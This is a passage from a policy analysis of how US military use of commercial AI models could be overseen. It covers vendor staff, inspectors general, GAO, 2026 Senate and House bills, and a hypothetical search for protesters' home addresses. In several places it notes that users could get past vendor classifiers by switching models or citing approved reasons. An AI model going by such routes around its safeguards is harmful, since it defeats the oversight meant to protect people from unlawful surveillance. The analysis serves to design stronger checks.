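| SWIFT model | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Cleared third party | Good | Good | Partial | Good | Partial |

Embedded staff are rated "partial" on seeing, stopping and reporting. They may be able to read what OpenAI's classifiers flag. If an analyst is blocked, the analyst could switch to another model. Embedded staff can report to an inspector general, but their own executives may not be cleared to hear what they report. They have no known right to be given reasons or access to compartments, and they depend on both their employer and their hosts.

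A court could order the Pentagon to give a monitor access to every system, and the monitor would report to a judge. But the Pentagon would probably withhold its lawyers' advice, as companies do. The monitor could only recommend changes unless the judge stepped in, which takes time. The judge would protect the monitor from dismissal, but judges defer to the executive on national security. It is also hard to see who would sue the Pentagon to get such an order.

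The SWIFT model does best at stopping misuse because the scrutineers act before anyone sees the results. But they see only one system, and leaders can get past them by giving an approved reason. Reports go to the company and to occasional joint reviews. An AI company would lack SWIFT's independent income and the EU's backing, so the model rates "partial" for independence only if an outside body appoints some of the overseers, as the European Commission does for SWIFT.

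A third party, such as an inspector general, could compare the logs of all the vendors, then read the case file and the lawyers' memorandum. But inspectors general investigate and recommend, so a law would have to give them the power to order a pause before they could stop misuse. They also aren't fully independent, because the President and the defense secretary have powers over them. GAO, Congress's audit office, is harder to influence because the President can't dismiss its head. However, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress can't give executive powers to that official, so GAO could examine the logs but probably couldn't order a pause.

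The best design would therefore combine the third party with the vendor's own overseers. The vendor's team knows the model, runs the classifiers and could pause a task. The third party would see the other vendors' models and the reasons behind a search, and could report to people who don't depend on the contract.

### Checks that don't depend on the vendor

The Pentagon's inspector general could build most of the third party fastest by hiring engineers who can read model logs, although the government would be competing with AI companies for them. Hiring them would also address an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, who, according to the AI Now Institute, favours independent assessment of the companies' risks over relying on what the companies say.

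The Pentagon's testing office checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. The latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Just Security reports that resources for the offices that work to prevent and investigate civilian harm have also fallen drastically since early 2025, though their policies formally remain in place. These offices are most useful for dealing with mistakes in war, such as a model misidentifying a building. Even with full funding, the testers would be unlikely to catch the search for protesters' phones, because the model would be working properly.

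Congress also created a Pentagon steering committee on AI in the previous year's defence act, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that it got no staff or budget of its own. Its senior members may hand the work to subordinates with less power.

A duty to report to Congress is a small burden, but the Pentagon can answer late or vaguely. Lawmakers can make some of its funding depend on the answer. The contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, includes a limit on the Air Force secretary's travel funds until a briefing on a laboratory project takes place. Congress could do the same to obtain the AI contracts Warren asked for.

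The draft also shows that it is possible to check how people use models on a large scale. To measure how well staff are adopting AI, it would require yearly briefings on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, covering which models people choose, what work they do and how sophisticated their prompts are. An added line could require the briefings to report how many sessions involved data about people in the United States.

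### Proposals in Congress in 2026

In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a "five-second rule" so that people approving AI-assisted attacks would have at least a few seconds to think. An overseer could fairly easily check whether the rule was followed if the software recorded when each target appeared and when someone approved it.

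Several senators then proposed bills. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) summarises a broad framework for testing and human control. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) describes a narrower set of bans. Senator Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 2 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. None of the bills is known to have passed on its own. The provisions in the table come from the sponsors' summaries and Just Security's comparison.

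| Sponsor | What would help an overseer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Ban on warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of people in the US; yearly reports to Congress through 2037 | Exempts some weapons that the defense secretary finds safer, if Congress doesn't object |
| Slotkin | Explicit ban on domestic mass surveillance with Pentagon AI | Little beyond the bans, and the secretary can waive the one on autonomous weapons |
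| Gillibrand | Documentation and audits for high-consequence uses | The Pentagon can delay telling Congress about some of them |
| Schiff | A named commander accountable for each attack or type of attack | Little guidance on what records must contain |
| Kelly | Records of targeting decisions | The same |

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Coons and Reed's bill into its draft of the defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would require records of how a system selected a target and create a repository of AI failures and near misses. It would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators'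 bills.

The House version calls for a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons to cover AI that helps people plan missions and choose targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Just Security reports that the update would have to address auditability and human intervention.

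Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, report that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging lawmakers to include firm limits. Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, reported that three weeks later Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on cooperation with Israel. Neither version is known to have become law by early December. The two chambers normally negotiate a compromise and vote on it in December or January, so any of these provisions could still change or be dropped.

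The surveillance ban would help an overseer most. It would apply to every vendor's model, so the analyst couldn't avoid it by switching to Grok. It would also turn what may now be only a breach of OpenAI's contract into a violation of law, which an engineer could report with better protection. "Profile" and "target" fit a single search more naturally than "track" does, which weakens Brad Carson's argument that one search is not surveillance. The Pentagon could object that a warrant requirement like Coons and Reed's would slow efforts to protect its bases, since guards looking for people near a gate in Texas might have to pass the case to the police.

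Other parts of the Senate draft would help less. Its repository of failures wouldn't obviously cover a search that does exactly what its user wanted. The draft gives its higher risk rating to AI that uses data protected by the Privacy Act, but that law covers records an agency looks up by a person's name or other personal identifier, and officials could argue that a table of phone codes doesn't qualify. The draft also requires a way for human operators to shut down systems that behave illegally, but in the invented case the operator is the analyst who wants the addresses.

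Neither Coons and Reed's summary nor Just Security's comparison mentions any oversight role for vendors' staff.

### One search under two arrangements

Suppose a military unit starts querying purchased location data about Americans, and its analyst wants the home addresses of people who attended a demonstration. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data, and Maven takes in phone locations from various sources, according to Toh and Ayoub.

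Under the present arrangement, an OpenAI engineer may connect the broker's file to the model herself, and that could be the clearest warning she gets. The classifiers then allow a few lines of ordinary code, and the database returns the addresses. If she asks what the file is for, the section head can cite the lawyers' approval and end her access the same day, leaving her little evidence to show an inspector general.

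Under the combined design, the unit must file a record before it connects the data. An officer signs a record stating that the purpose is to protect a base. The vendor's overseer compares the record with the program and notices that the street corner is in a city with no base nearby and that the date is the day of a demonstration. She pauses the task before it produces any addresses, and a reviewer in the inspector general's office opens the case file.

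If the file contains a credible threat against the marchers, the reviewer allows a narrower search for one suspect's phone, but the pause has delayed that search by a few hours when hours mattered. If the file contains only a list of protest organisers, the reviewer blocks the search, and the third party informs the congressional committees. The agency's leaders could override the pause by falsely claiming that lives were at risk. They would get the addresses, but the inspector general would have a record of who gave the order.

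The unit couldn't avoid the check by switching to another company's model, because the duty to file a record is attached to the data and the third party reads every vendor's logs. If the unit filed nothing, the third party could look for programs that had used American coordinates without a matching record. But an experienced analyst could write and run the same program without an AI model. The combined design would miss that search, and so would a law that restricted only the use of AI. To cover it, Congress would have to limit what the Pentagon may do with purchased location data, whatever software it uses.
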